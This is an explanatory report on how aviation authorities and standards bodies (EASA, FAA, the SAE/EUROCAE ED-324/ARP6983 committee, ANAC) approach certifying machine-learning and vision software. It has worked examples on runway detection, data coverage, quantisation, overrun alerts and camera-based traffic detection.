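Holloway gives two reasons for including Innocuity: reused components with unneeded features, and derived requirements. In both cases, an engineer can usually identify the part involved. The odometer's developers could list its modules and any unused library functions, then examine each one. Nobody can divide a neural network this way, because the same weights produce both its right and wrong answers.

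Paul and colleagues base their case on the failure conditions of GE's network rather than on identifying its parts, even though the network has only 128 inputs and about 2,300 weights. They list the failure conditions and require a safeguard against each, either in the network component or in a component that receives its output. They reason that if every harmful behaviour is on the list and has a safeguard, no part of the network can have an unacceptable effect.

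The conclusion follows only if the list is complete, which Paul and colleagues concede is hard to prove. They try to solve this by defining a failure condition broadly, as any behaviour of the network that can contribute to a failure of the larger system, including a wrong answer to an ordinary image it has not seen before. The definition covers all harmful behaviour but does not indicate when a wrong answer will occur. The case for Innocuity therefore depends on the downstream component, which in their design compares the outputs of three networks and can miss an error that all three share.

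Wasson and Holloway (2022), who support the Overarching Properties, acknowledge in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* that the community has few leads for showing satisfactorily that a learned system has no unintended behaviour. They think it helps to contain such behaviour through the system's architecture, but would prefer to prevent it.

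### How an assessor would decide

The working group spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for judging whether a product has the properties. It considered examining the product directly and examining whether the applicant's process would produce a suitable one. Case studies by RESSAC, a European research project, found deficiencies in both approaches. The group then turned to structured arguments, in which the applicant states a conclusion, the premises that support it and the reasoning that connects them. An argument can also include defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it.

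Part of an argument for the odometer might look like this:

- **Conclusion:** While the aircraft is stopped, a passing airliner will not cause an undetected wrong position.
- **Premises:** The wheel sensors read zero when the aircraft is stopped. The software rejects the odometer's result if its speed differs from the wheel speed by more than 0.2 metres per second.
- **Reasoning:** The airliner can mislead the odometer only by making it report movement, and the comparison catches that movement.
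- **Defeater:** A very slow vehicle could cause an error below the limit, and in one minute the position could drift by up to 12 metres.

The defeater shows that the conclusion does not follow for all traffic. The developer could lower the limit, or have the software hold the position fixed whenever the wheels are still, and then revise the argument.

Wasson and Holloway advise assessors to examine an argument one step at a time and ask, among other things, whether the step is properly formed and whether each premise is believable. A premise that needs support becomes the conclusion of another step. They find that people can follow arguments of tens of steps, or perhaps a few hundred, but not longer ones. They also warn against diagrams that support one conclusion with a long row of evidence and no reasoning, which they consider a checklist in another form.

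This method shows an assessor where evidence is missing, but not how much evidence is enough. In an example about a learned collision-avoidance function, Wasson and Holloway argue that a test method is suitable because it has "property X" and "property Y", which research must eventually name. Two assessors could reach different decisions on the same argument, whereas an applicant under DO-178C knows most of the objectives in advance.

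Daw and Holloway accept this loss of certainty. They argue that there is no broad agreement on what the objectives should be for a new technology, so applicants must propose and defend the objectives as well as the activities that meet them. They see the properties' abstractness as a strength, because the same three questions apply to very different products. This is a good approach for the first few products of a kind, but each applicant must do work that a standards committee normally does once for everyone, and authorities need staff who can judge the result. Holloway says that standard ways of evaluating arguments are not foolproof and require training and experience.

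Nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are enough to justify approval, as Holloway acknowledges. Since 2016, proponents have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three but should still be refused approval, and by 2019 nobody had done so. This is weak evidence, because the stakeholders' wishes include all safety and regulatory requirements, so almost any serious flaw would mean the product lacked one of the properties. Holloway adds that nobody has proved the current standards sufficient in theory either. However, those standards have a long and impressive safety record, and there has been no opportunity to establish one for the properties.

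### Trials and standing in 2026

Daw and Holloway list 14 projects that have tried the Overarching Properties, including a system that keeps drones inside permitted areas, the controls of an auxiliary power unit, and several code generators. Five of the projects involve AI, including a vision system that guides aircraft to a runway. Its developers built their arguments around the quality of the training data, performance measures, and the detection of unfamiliar images.

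*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study for the FAA, applied the properties to two networks that estimate the charge and health of a flight recorder's backup battery. The failure conditions were only minor. According to Daw and Holloway, the project established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because the data did not fully represent real use. Battery measurements are far simpler than camera images, so a vision applicant should expect at least as much difficulty.

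Daw and Holloway conclude that real and realistic projects are using the properties successfully. The projects show that engineers can build such arguments and find gaps by doing so, but none of the 14 descriptions mentions an authority approving a product on this basis.

The FAA and NASA were evaluating the properties as an alternative means of compliance in 2023. In July 2026, Paul and colleagues still described them as "being considered" by both agencies, in a report marked as not FAA policy. Because the FAA allows alternatives to DO-178C, an applicant can propose the properties for a particular product, but would have to persuade the agency without published guidance to rely on. GE's approach would apply the properties only to the learned component and allow existing standards for the rest of the system. Paul and colleagues leave open how to estimate a network's probability of failure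 and how to test whether a dataset represents complex operating conditions. EASA has built its guidance around learning assurance, which sets more specific objectives for data and training.

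## New guidance for machine learning from EASA, the FAA and the standards committees

Applicants who want more specific objectives than the Overarching Properties provide can turn to three bodies of guidance, none of them finished. EASA has published concept papers and proposed a rule. A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is drafting a standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The FAA agrees on terms with applicants one project at a time.

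All of these bodies accept that DO-178C's route from requirement to code does not work for a trained network. *Technical Discipline*, an FAA web page on machine learning, says that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* draws on EASA's framework because the CAA finds the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning.

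### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA proposed learning assurance in its first draft guidance on machine learning. According to Aviation Today's *EASA awaits industry feedback* (2021), the agency wanted to shift assurance towards the data and the learning process. It saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a network trained on samples would perform well enough on unseen data.

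The later definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote from Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, covers the same planned and systematic work as ordinary development assurance, but applies it to errors in a "data-driven learning process". The result must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance". This departs from DO-178C because a component can now meet its requirements and still be wrong on some inputs, as long as its errors are no more frequent than the requirements allow.

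Engineers draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and verification going up the right. Learning assurance joins two Vs into a W. The first goes from requirements through data and training to a verified model. The second covers implementing that model in the flight computer's software and hardware, then testing the result.

For a runway detector, the first V would start with requirements for how accurately and how often the network must find the runway. The applicant would also define the operational design domain in measurable terms, such as distance, approach angle, light and rain. Requirements for the data come next. Under EASA's objectives DM-07 and DM-08, the applicant defines what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, and verifies the data against those definitions. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for its *Navigating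 the Runway*, that training, validation and test data must also be independent of one another.

EASA wants evidence that no safety gap remains in the domain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), the agency suggests dividing the domain into boxes, then checking how much data each box contains and how stable the model is there. Daedalean did something similar with aircraft positions. But each added condition multiplies the number of boxes. Ten conditions with five ranges each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million boxes, and Daedalean's 200,000 real images could cover at most 2 per cent of them.

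A developer might instead cover every pair of conditions. Ten conditions form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in all, which is manageable. But the data could still lack any image that combines low sun, wet asphalt and worn markings. Werner (2026) points out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA does not specify the tools or processes for meeting its objectives. The applicant therefore has to choose a compromise like this and defend it.

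Under objective LM-03, the applicant must identify the hardware and software used to train the model on the ground. The applicant has to qualify them only when claiming credit for them, for example by arguing that the training process reliably produces a safe model. EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training environment as little as possible and to concentrate on the frozen model it produces.

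The developer then verifies the model. LM-02 and LM-05 call for suitable performance measures and tests on independent data that reflect operating conditions. LM-04 adds quantifiable bounds on generalisation, meaning limits on how much worse the model may do on new data. The standard theoretical bound is useless for a network with millions of weights, so developers must rely mostly on test images. If the requirement allows one missed runway in 1,000 approaches, about 3,000 independent approaches without a miss would show with 95 per cent confidence that the average miss rate meets it. Showing this separately for each of ten combinations of weather and light would take about 30,000 approaches.

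### From the trained model to the flight model

The model that passes these tests usually has to be changed before it can run on the aircraft. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers and then convert the weights to 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time. If the 8-bit format spreads 255 values evenly from −1 to 1, the nearest value to a weight of 0.0183 is 0.0157, which is 14 per cent smaller. Over millions of weights, such changes may largely cancel out or may move a confidence score across its threshold. Under LM-06, the applicant must document each transformation and demonstrate that it has not degraded the model's behaviour.

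DO-178C alone would not catch a bad conversion. If the software requirement is to multiply by 0.0157, code that does so passes every test, even though the trained model used 0.0183. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to compare the integrated system with the trained model, because examining each software or hardware item separately can't verify how faithful the implementation is. If the flight hardware or development environment later changes, the applicant must analyze which objectives it has to meet again.

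The W-shaped process leaves a chain of records. This invented example for a runway detector is the counterpart of the landing-gear trace.

| Record | Content | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement SYS-2 | The system shall miss the selected runway on no more than 1 in 1,000 approaches within the design domain. | Aircraft function "guide the landing" |
| Domain entry ODD-6 | Runway surface: dry or wet | SYS-2 |
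| Data requirement DATA-6 | At least 500 approaches to wet runways, at 20 or more airports, with corners marked to within 2 pixels | ODD-6 |
| Training set D-3 | Images, each tagged with the data requirements it meets | DATA-6 and others |
| Trained model M-12 | Weights, with the version and settings of the training program | D-3 |
| Test results T-12 | Misses by M-12 in each condition, on approaches absent from D-3 | SYS-2, M-12 |
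| Flight model F-12 | Converted weights, with a comparison of outputs | M-12 |

A reviewer can use this chain to notice that nobody collected images of wet runways. Like Daedalean's records, the chain shows which models were trained on faulty markings, but not what any weight does. The link between D-3 and M-12 is a training run, which no reviewer can check by reading, so behaviour that no requirement covers can go unnoticed.

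According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's latest draft describes the operational domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who can't trace an output to a rule can at least show that it occurred within the declared conditions. This helps in deciding when to trust the detector, but a misleading reflection can also occur within those conditions.

EASA tries to fill some of the gap with explainability. Developers and investigators need technical insight into how inputs lead to outputs, for example from heat maps that mark the important parts of an image, while pilots need only what helps them use the result. Where full insight is impossible, the agency expects additional safety measures. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter, and told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track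 how they process their inputs. Read strictly, that position would rule out the runway detector, however well it performed.

### EASA's concept papers and rulemaking

Applicants have been working with Concept Paper Issue 2, from March 2024. EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable but not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". They take effect for a project when EASA writes them into a certification review item or a special condition.

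Issue 2 covers only machine learning, and only two levels of automation. At Level 1, the system assists a person who makes every decision. At Level 2, it can also carry out actions while a person oversees and can override it. These levels describe who has authority, whereas assurance levels A to E depend on how much harm a failure could do. A device that reads runway signs aloud would be Level 1, and one that brakes when the crew does not react would probably be Level 2.

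Proposed Issue 3, from June 2026, is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current roadmap. EASA has added reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stated facts and rules. The draft also covers Level 3, where the human may be at a remote location or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system and aims to bound and manage the uncertainty instead. The draft reportedly allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real service to gather data. Such operations could supply the thousands of approaches needed to test a runway detector directly.

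EASA is developing binding rules separately, under rulemaking task RMT.0742. Article 108 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act directs the agency to reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in aviation rules. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and should maintain the current level of safety. The agency told Halldale that it would limit the criticality of AI systems at first and would not allow them to keep learning in service. Developers would retrain offline and introduce each new model through a controlled change.

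The first proposal is a general framework and does not yet connect to the rules for particular kinds of aviation. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to make that connection, according to *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025). Comments on the first closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses and that the second proposal was still to come. For now, a maker of vision software in Europe has to negotiate terms for each project.

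### ED-324/ARP6983: a layer above the software standard

The joint committee's draft standard covers much the same ground as EASA's learning assurance, in a form that both authorities could recognise. Its central concept is the machine-learning constituent, which SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, defines as one or more models together with the data processing they need. Engineers treat the constituent "as a single entity for assurance purposes". It may contain several software and hardware items, such as a network on its own processor and the program that prepares its images, or it may be part of one item, such as a small network inside a larger program.

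The constituent forms a layer between ARP4754B and DO-178C. The ARP4754B process gives it requirements and an assurance level, as it would for any other part of the system. Developers then follow the new standard for the data, training and verification of the model. Below that, DO-178C applies unchanged to the software, and DO-254 to the hardware. In Daedalean's landing system, the networks and the software that resizes their images would belong to the constituent. Programmers would still write requirements for the networks' multiplications and additions, trace those requirements to code and measure structural coverage. The conversion from image geometry to aircraft position could remain conventional software outside the constituent.

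This arrangement keeps decades of accepted practice for everything except the learned behaviour. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a processor design for running networks, treats reliance on DO-178C and DO-254 as a primary purpose of the standard. The safety assessment above the constituent also stays largely the same, with added interpretations for machine learning. That is less reassuring, because the taxiing example had problems at that stage, before anyone reached the software.

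The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that do not change in service. It leaves out information security, so an applicant would need other guidance, such as EASA's, to address attacks such as false markings painted to mislead a camera.

The standard also stops at level C. The committee presents this limit as a safeguard, because the functional hazard assessment comes first and an applicant can't use the standard if the assessment leads to a level above C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA excludes the same levels for now because it sees too little operating experience and no accepted assurance techniques. The amount of testing required also favours stopping at level C, because directly demonstrating the usual level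 B failure limit takes a hundred times as many hours as demonstrating the level C limit.

The level C limit excludes some of the most useful vision functions. The network in Boniol and colleagues' taxiing system needs level B, and GE's networks for staying on the runway centreline need level A. Daedalean's landing guidance system is within the limit as long as a pilot can watch the runway, but not if the aircraft lands itself.

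The committee has not yet published the standard. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication that June. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) described ED-324 as still a draft on 2 October. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, gives 31 December 2026 as the target and lists the group's next meeting on 7 December. The group expects to publish a collection of use cases and other supporting material by the end of June 2027, so early applicants may have the objectives several months before official examples of how to meet them.

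### The FAA's roadmap and six properties

The FAA began work on machine learning a few years after EASA and chose to learn from individual projects before writing general guidance. An applicant proposes a function, and the two sides record an agreed means of compliance in an issue paper. One of the first such agreements covers a Collins Aerospace function that advises pilots on cruising altitude.

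The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out the principles behind this approach. Applicants should use existing methods unless these are clearly insufficient. They should start with low-criticality functions, and can gain experience on drones or cargo flights before moving to riskier uses. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in operation, and will focus on learned AI first. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility lies with the designers. This is Version I of the roadmap, and the FAA intends to revise it as technology, standards and experience develop.

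According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of the roadmap, certification will involve showing that AI decisions are traceable to requirements. This is awkward for machine vision because a network's decisions can be traced to requirements only through the looser chain of datasets and test results.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six properties that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and demonstrate on the deployed system. The last column applies each property to a runway detector.

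| Property | Meaning | Possible evidence for a runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected answers in the modelling data | Distance in pixels between the calculated and marked corners |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Outlines of runways in daylight; outputs at night, if the domain covers only daylight |
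| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions in use | Corner errors at airports absent from the modelling data |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | The share of errors that fall within the range the network reports |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes slightly | Movement of a corner when the image becomes 1 per cent brighter |
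| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs by the modelling data | Images for every permitted distance, angle and type of light |

Daedalean's extractor shows why an applicant needs more than the first of these. It was precise on familiar runways, but on unfamiliar ones it made much larger errors and was overconfident. Its precision on familiar runways did not reveal either problem, though a test of the level of confidence should reveal the overconfidence.

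The definition of unintended behaviour is narrower than the one engineers use for conventional systems. If the design domain includes snow and the detector wrongly detects a runway in a snowy field, the false detection counts towards expected error. It would be unintended behaviour only if snow were outside the domain. This makes the property easier to test, but a good average can then hide a rare and dangerous response inside the domain.

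### Judging the process or the finished model

The FAA's main concern about ED-324/ARP6983 is that it concentrates more on how developers build a model than on the model they deploy. The criticism is reasonable, because development records cannot show everything that measuring the deployed model can. For example, Daedalean's four extractor networks were all built and trained alike, so finding the most accurate one requires measurement. Measurement also applies equally to a network from a supplier with incomplete development records.

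In its presentation to the FAA, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee describes its approach as performance-based, because safety in machine learning depends on performance thresholds and accepted error. System-level requirements govern performance, data quality and process. The committee also argues that a deployed model is software, so it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. That view fits DO-178C better than it fits a detector that may miss one runway in 1,000. It is compatible with the performance-based approach only if "correct" means that the model meets its statistical requirement, even when a particular answer is wrong.

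A stronger argument for examining the process is that measurements depend on it. If annotators always mark the start of a runway ten metres too far along, a network that learns this mistake will score well on test images labelled the same way, and its expected error will look small. Only a check on the labelling, or a comparison with surveyed positions, would reveal the error. Measurement also becomes impractical at low failure rates, which is why regulators adopted development assurance for conventional software.

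The EASA and FAA approaches already overlap. EASA's learning assurance includes performance tests on independent data, and the FAA's data completeness is a property of the dataset rather than of the deployed model. In practice, the approaches differ when the evidence conflicts. A poorly calibrated network should fail under either one, even if the developer's records are excellent. A developer with excellent measurements but no account of where the images came from would have a better chance with the FAA, although it would struggle to show that the data were complete.

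Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for manufacturers that need approval in both the US and Europe, worry that producing two separate sets of evidence would make machine learning too expensive to certify. They want both agencies to endorse the joint standard, use the existing US–EU safety agreement to accept each other's findings, and run joint pilot projects. EASA wants the draft standard finished in time for its rulemaking and insists that it keep covering air traffic management as well as aircraft.

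### What happens to the mismatches

The table sets the difficulties from the earlier examples against the new guidance. The drafts may still change.

| Mismatch with existing guidance | Response in the new guidance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No low-level requirements explain the weights | Requirements for the domain, data and performance | Closed at levels C and D, by asking for different evidence |
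| Nobody can trace a weight to a function | Records linking requirements, datasets and models | Softened; the records reveal omissions but not unwanted behaviour |
| One image can give full structural coverage | Coverage of the design domain by data | Softened; the number of combinations is too large to cover fully |
| Software must behave repeatably | Frozen models and controlled updates | Closed for most networks |
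| The flight model may differ from the trained one | Comparison after conversion and tests after integration | Closed, if the test images are adequate |
| Training tools may introduce errors | Qualification when the applicant claims credit for them | Closed in principle |
| An algorithm can be wrong with nothing broken, at an unknown rate | Performance measures within the design domain | Softened |
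| Redundant networks may make the same mistake | No reduction in assurance level under EASA's Issue 2 | Left; the rule limits reliance on redundancy without measuring shared errors |
| Some functions need level A or B | Excluded for now | Left |

EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that organisations use in their own work. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA wrote that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A network that labels training images could therefore go without qualification if people checked every label, but checking them all would remove much of the reason for using the network.

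Learning assurance gives the safety team a figure it did not have before, the error rate per image or per approach measured in tests. The safety assessment needs the rate of undetected errors in flight, which also depends on how many errors the monitor misses. The committee's added interpretations may help convert the first rate into the second, but they can't supply data on the monitor's misses.

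### Vision software that does not learn

The eVO odometer can also be wrong when nothing has broken, but most of the new guidance does not apply to it because Issue 2 and the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 cover only machine learning. One of eVO's two corner detectors, FAST, is partly learned, so someone could argue that these documents cover eVO, but a developer could avoid the argument by using the other detector.

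Proposed Issue 3 makes the question harder to answer. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* has a slide on the technologies that need guidance, which lists "search and optimisation methods" among logic- and knowledge-based approaches, another name for the symbolic AI that the new draft covers. EASA's general definition of AI also includes technology that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions. A program that searches for the camera position that best fits an image could meet both descriptions.

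A narrower reading is more likely. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA distinguishes symbolic AI from traditional programs with hand-written, fully traceable rules. In symbolic AI, a reasoning engine draws its own inferences from a knowledge base. eVO has no knowledge base, and a developer could trace each step of its search to a requirement. Waller's examples of optimisation also come from planning problems, namely managing air traffic flow and conflicts between drones. If every program that searched for a best fit counted as AI, the position solver in an ordinary satellite receiver might too.

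On the narrower reading, only ARP4754B and DO-178C apply to the odometer. Its developer could use the methods of learning assurance by defining the operating conditions, collecting test sequences for each and measuring how often the stated uncertainty is too small, but no standard would explain how to do this. The level C limit would also not apply to the odometer. Both components of the taxiing system need level B, so the new guidance would exclude the network, but an applicant could still propose the odometer under the existing standards.

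## Three learned functions submitted for certification

Some manufacturers have submitted learned functions to the authorities without waiting for the committees to finish. Collins Aerospace has agreed terms with the FAA for a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. Embraer has won approval in Brazil for a runway overrun alert that uses neural networks. Avidyne, a US avionics maker, applied in 2021 to certify PilotEye, a camera system it developed with Daedalean to spot other aircraft.

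| | Recommended Cruise Level | Embraer overrun alert | PilotEye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A suggested altitude | A warning that the aircraft may not stop in time | An alert about an object in the air |
| Main input | Flight data | A few measurements and settings | Camera images |
| Assurance level | D | Not announced | C |
| Status in December 2026 | Evidence agreed with the FAA | Approved in Brazil under a special condition | No approval announced |

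All three functions only inform the pilot. PilotEye has progressed the slowest, partly because a camera image is much harder to test than a short list of numbers.

### A network in place of a heavier calculation

Recommended Cruise Level suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The best altitude changes during a flight because an airliner gets lighter as it burns fuel and can usually fly more efficiently higher up, although a strong headwind there may cancel the saving. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the function as a compact network that replaces a computationally intensive algorithm. Collins deliberately chose a function of low criticality for this trial. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

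Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper that described the network's structure, its intended use and its operational design domain. The paper also explained where the training data came from, how Collins had prepared it, and which tools and settings it had used for training. Test results showed that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability. EASA asks for much the same material under its learning assurance process, but Collins and the FAA had to agree only on what one product needed.

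They agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. Being a small part of a larger program did not reduce the assurance required for the network.

Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report approval of the finished equipment, which is a separate step. They conclude that authorities can certify new machine-learning algorithms under existing processes. The project supports the narrower conclusion that an authority and an applicant can agree on the evidence for a level D function whose advice the pilot is free to ignore.

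### Embraer's runway overrun alert

An aircraft overruns when it can't stop before the end of the runway. High speed, rain and a tailwind each reduce the margin, and the crew may not realise how little is left, as de Vries (2026) explains in *EASA Certifies Embraer's Runway Overrun Alert System for the E2 Jet Family*. Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System continuously recalculates the stopping distance on approach and after touchdown. It cannot brake by itself, but if the remaining runway looks too short, it warns the crew, who can climb away or brake harder.

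On 29 December 2025, Brazil's civil aviation authority, ANAC, announced that it had approved such a system for an Embraer aircraft. It had also issued a special condition on artificial intelligence in aircraft, including neural networks. A special condition adds requirements where the existing rules do not cover a new feature. According to ANAC, the system uses frozen multi-layer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network in which each layer of units feeds the next. ANAC classes it as Level 1, meaning it only gives warnings.

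ANAC's announcement does not give an assurance level, the condition's requirements or any error rates, so it does not show whether Brazil asked for more or less evidence than the FAA or EASA would.

ANAC did not name the aircraft either. It could be one of the E2 airliners or the Praetor 600E business jet, which both have an overrun alert. ANAC's *Operational Suitability Data (OSD)* (2025), which records what the authority has evaluated for flight crews, lists the alert for the E2 in September 2024. Air Data News' *EASA approves runway overrun warning system for Embraer E2 jets* dates ANAC's certification of the E2 version to 2026, some time after the special condition. Embraer announced on 17 July 2026 that EASA had certified it too, for the E190-E2 and E195-E2. 50skyshades' *Next-generation Praetor 600E earns triple certification from ANAC, FAA and EASA* (2026) reported the Praetor's approval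 in April.

Reports of EASA's decision on the E2 do not mention neural networks. *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (Donald, 2026) refers to "predictive algorithms", and de Vries calls the system "energy-based". Either description could fit a neural network or a conventional program. If ANAC's announcement concerned the E2 or the Praetor, EASA has probably also accepted a learned function on a certified aircraft, but the public record does not confirm it.

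### Eight numbers and a known answer

In February 2016, Embraer applied for a patent on a neural network that calculates the remaining runway distance. *Landing distance monitor* (Marques, 2019) lists eight possible inputs: pressure altitude, air temperature, wind speed, weight, airspeed, autobrake setting, runway slope and runway condition. The approved system may use different inputs, but it also uses a neural network to calculate that distance.

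A network is useful here because it is small. Suppose engineers stored the stopping distance for ten values of each input. The table would have 10⁸ entries and, at four bytes each, would take up 400 megabytes. A network with eight inputs, two layers of 32 units and one output has

(8 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 32 + 32) + (32 + 1) = 1,377

weights and constants, which take up about 5.5 kilobytes. ANAC gives low use of memory and processing as Embraer's reason for choosing networks. Each of the four networks in Daedalean's runway extractor is more than 1,600 times as large as this example.

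The inputs also have known ranges. A few lines of conventional code can reject an impossible weight or a landing speed outside the range the developers tested. Such a check can still pass an unusual combination of ordinary values, but engineers can look for those combinations because there are only eight inputs.

The greatest advantage is a known answer to test against. An aircraft that touches down at speed v and slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of

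d = v² / 2a.

An aircraft braking from 70 metres per second at 2.5 metres per second squared stops in 980 metres. A real calculation would add the flare before touchdown, the delay before braking and the effects of wind and slope, but engineers already know how to do this. For Recommended Cruise Level, Bezzecchi and colleagues confirm that a conventional algorithm exists. ANAC does not say that the networks in Embraer's alert replace a calculation that needs more processing, but its remark about processing suggests that they do. Embraer must in any case establish landing distances for each airliner's flight manual.

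With a reference calculation, a developer can require the network's answer to be within 40 metres of the reference for every permitted input. No runway detector has such a requirement. The reference supplies the correct answer for any test, so nobody needs to label test data. At 10,000 comparisons a second, a computer would check all 10⁸ combinations in under three hours.

Testers also need to know what happens between the tested values. Take speed alone, and suppose they test every half metre per second up to 80, so that no speed is more than 0.25 from a tested one. The reference distance rises by at most 80 / 2.5 = 32 metres for each extra metre per second. If analysis of the weights shows that the network's answer changes by at most 40 metres, the difference between the two can change by no more than

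(32 + 40) × 0.25 = 18 metres

between a tested speed and any other. If the worst error in the tests is 20 metres, the worst error at any speed is at most 38, which meets the requirement.

Each of the eight inputs needs an allowance of this kind, and the allowances add up, so ten values per input would be too coarse. Halving the spacing for all eight multiplies the number of tests by about 2⁸ = 256, which raises the testing time from three hours to a month. That is still practical with several computers, and mathematical proofs about outputs are also much easier for a network this small. The weights are as untraceable as those of a runway detector, but this matters less when the developer can check nearly everything the network does.

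The reference can be wrong too. The network's total error has two parts:

network − truth = (network − reference) + (reference − truth).

If the runway is reported as dry but is slippery, and the aircraft can slow at only 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1,633 metres to stop instead of 980. A network that copied the reference perfectly would underestimate the distance by about 650 metres. A conventional alert would make the same mistake, so the safety assessment has to deal with it whether or not the software learns. Comparing the network with the reference measures only the error that learning adds.

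### Spotting aircraft by camera

PilotEye watches for birds, gliders, parachutes and other hazards in flight, including aircraft that do not broadcast their position. *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, says the system's networks can identify objects from a few pixels. The system tolerates some dirt, fog and rain on the lens, but performs worse as visibility falls.

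A rough calculation shows why a few pixels have to be enough. Suppose the camera's image is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, giving a focal length of about 3,460 pixels. A light aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan is approaching head-on at a closing speed of 100 metres per second.

| Distance | Time until they meet | Wingspan in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km | 40 seconds | 9 pixels |
| 2 km | 20 seconds | 17 pixels |
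| 1 km | 10 seconds | 35 pixels |

At 4 kilometres the fuselage is about one pixel high. An aircraft on a steady collision course grows in the image but stays at nearly the same point, and a speck of dirt on the lens also stays at the same point, so movement across the image gives little help.

A range check is useless for these inputs because every pixel has a brightness between 0 and 255, whether the image shows a glider, a cloud or an insect on the lens. Testers also have no older calculation that takes the brightness values and returns the correct answer. They can compare detections with the positions that some aircraft broadcast, but PilotEye is most useful for objects that broadcast nothing. For those, people have to mark the images by hand, or the company has to arrange encounters in the air.

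Cima and colleagues used visual traffic detection as the main example in EASA's second joint project with Daedalean, from July 2020 to May 2021. They chose it partly because its complexity was typical of the products they expected to come later. In their safety assessment, they define the failure conditions to which the network contributes and consider how to assign assurance levels to the network and the other components. They also cover the conventional tracking software that connects detections from one image to the next, including the kinds of error that reach it and the uncertainty of each detection.

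For such a system, the obvious failure conditions are a missed aircraft, a false alert and an alert that points to the wrong part of the sky. A missed aircraft leaves pilots roughly where they would have been without the system, since they still have to look out. That makes level C, the usual level for a major failure condition, a reasonable choice. Level C is harder to justify if pilots look out less because they trust the system. A false alert could also make them turn towards traffic they haven't seen.

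Tracking can reduce both misses and false alerts. Suppose the network detects a real aircraft in 80 per cent of images and reports a false object at any given point in 1 per cent. The tracker raises an alert only after three detections in five images. If errors in successive images are independent, the chance of missing a real aircraft over those five images is

1 − (10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵) ≈ 0.06,

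down from 0.2 for a single image. The chance of a false alert at that point falls from one in 100 to about one in 100,000. But errors in successive images tend to go together, as with the runway detector, and a grey aircraft against a grey hillside may be invisible in all five. The safety assessment therefore needs to know how long errors last as well as how often they occur, and a test on separate still images cannot measure that.

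### The terms set in 2022

In December 2021, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. According to *Behind the Scenes*, an article by Daedalean in Future Transport News, EASA would validate the project at the same time. Daedalean's roadmap, *Robust & Safe*, says that the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA a certification review item in April 2022.

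That month EASA issued a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (dated 19 April 2022), which probably reflects the terms. It names no applicant but says that recent projects had proposed to include a deep neural network. The condition is very short and requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in one chapter of EASA's first concept paper, and to plan the development accordingly.

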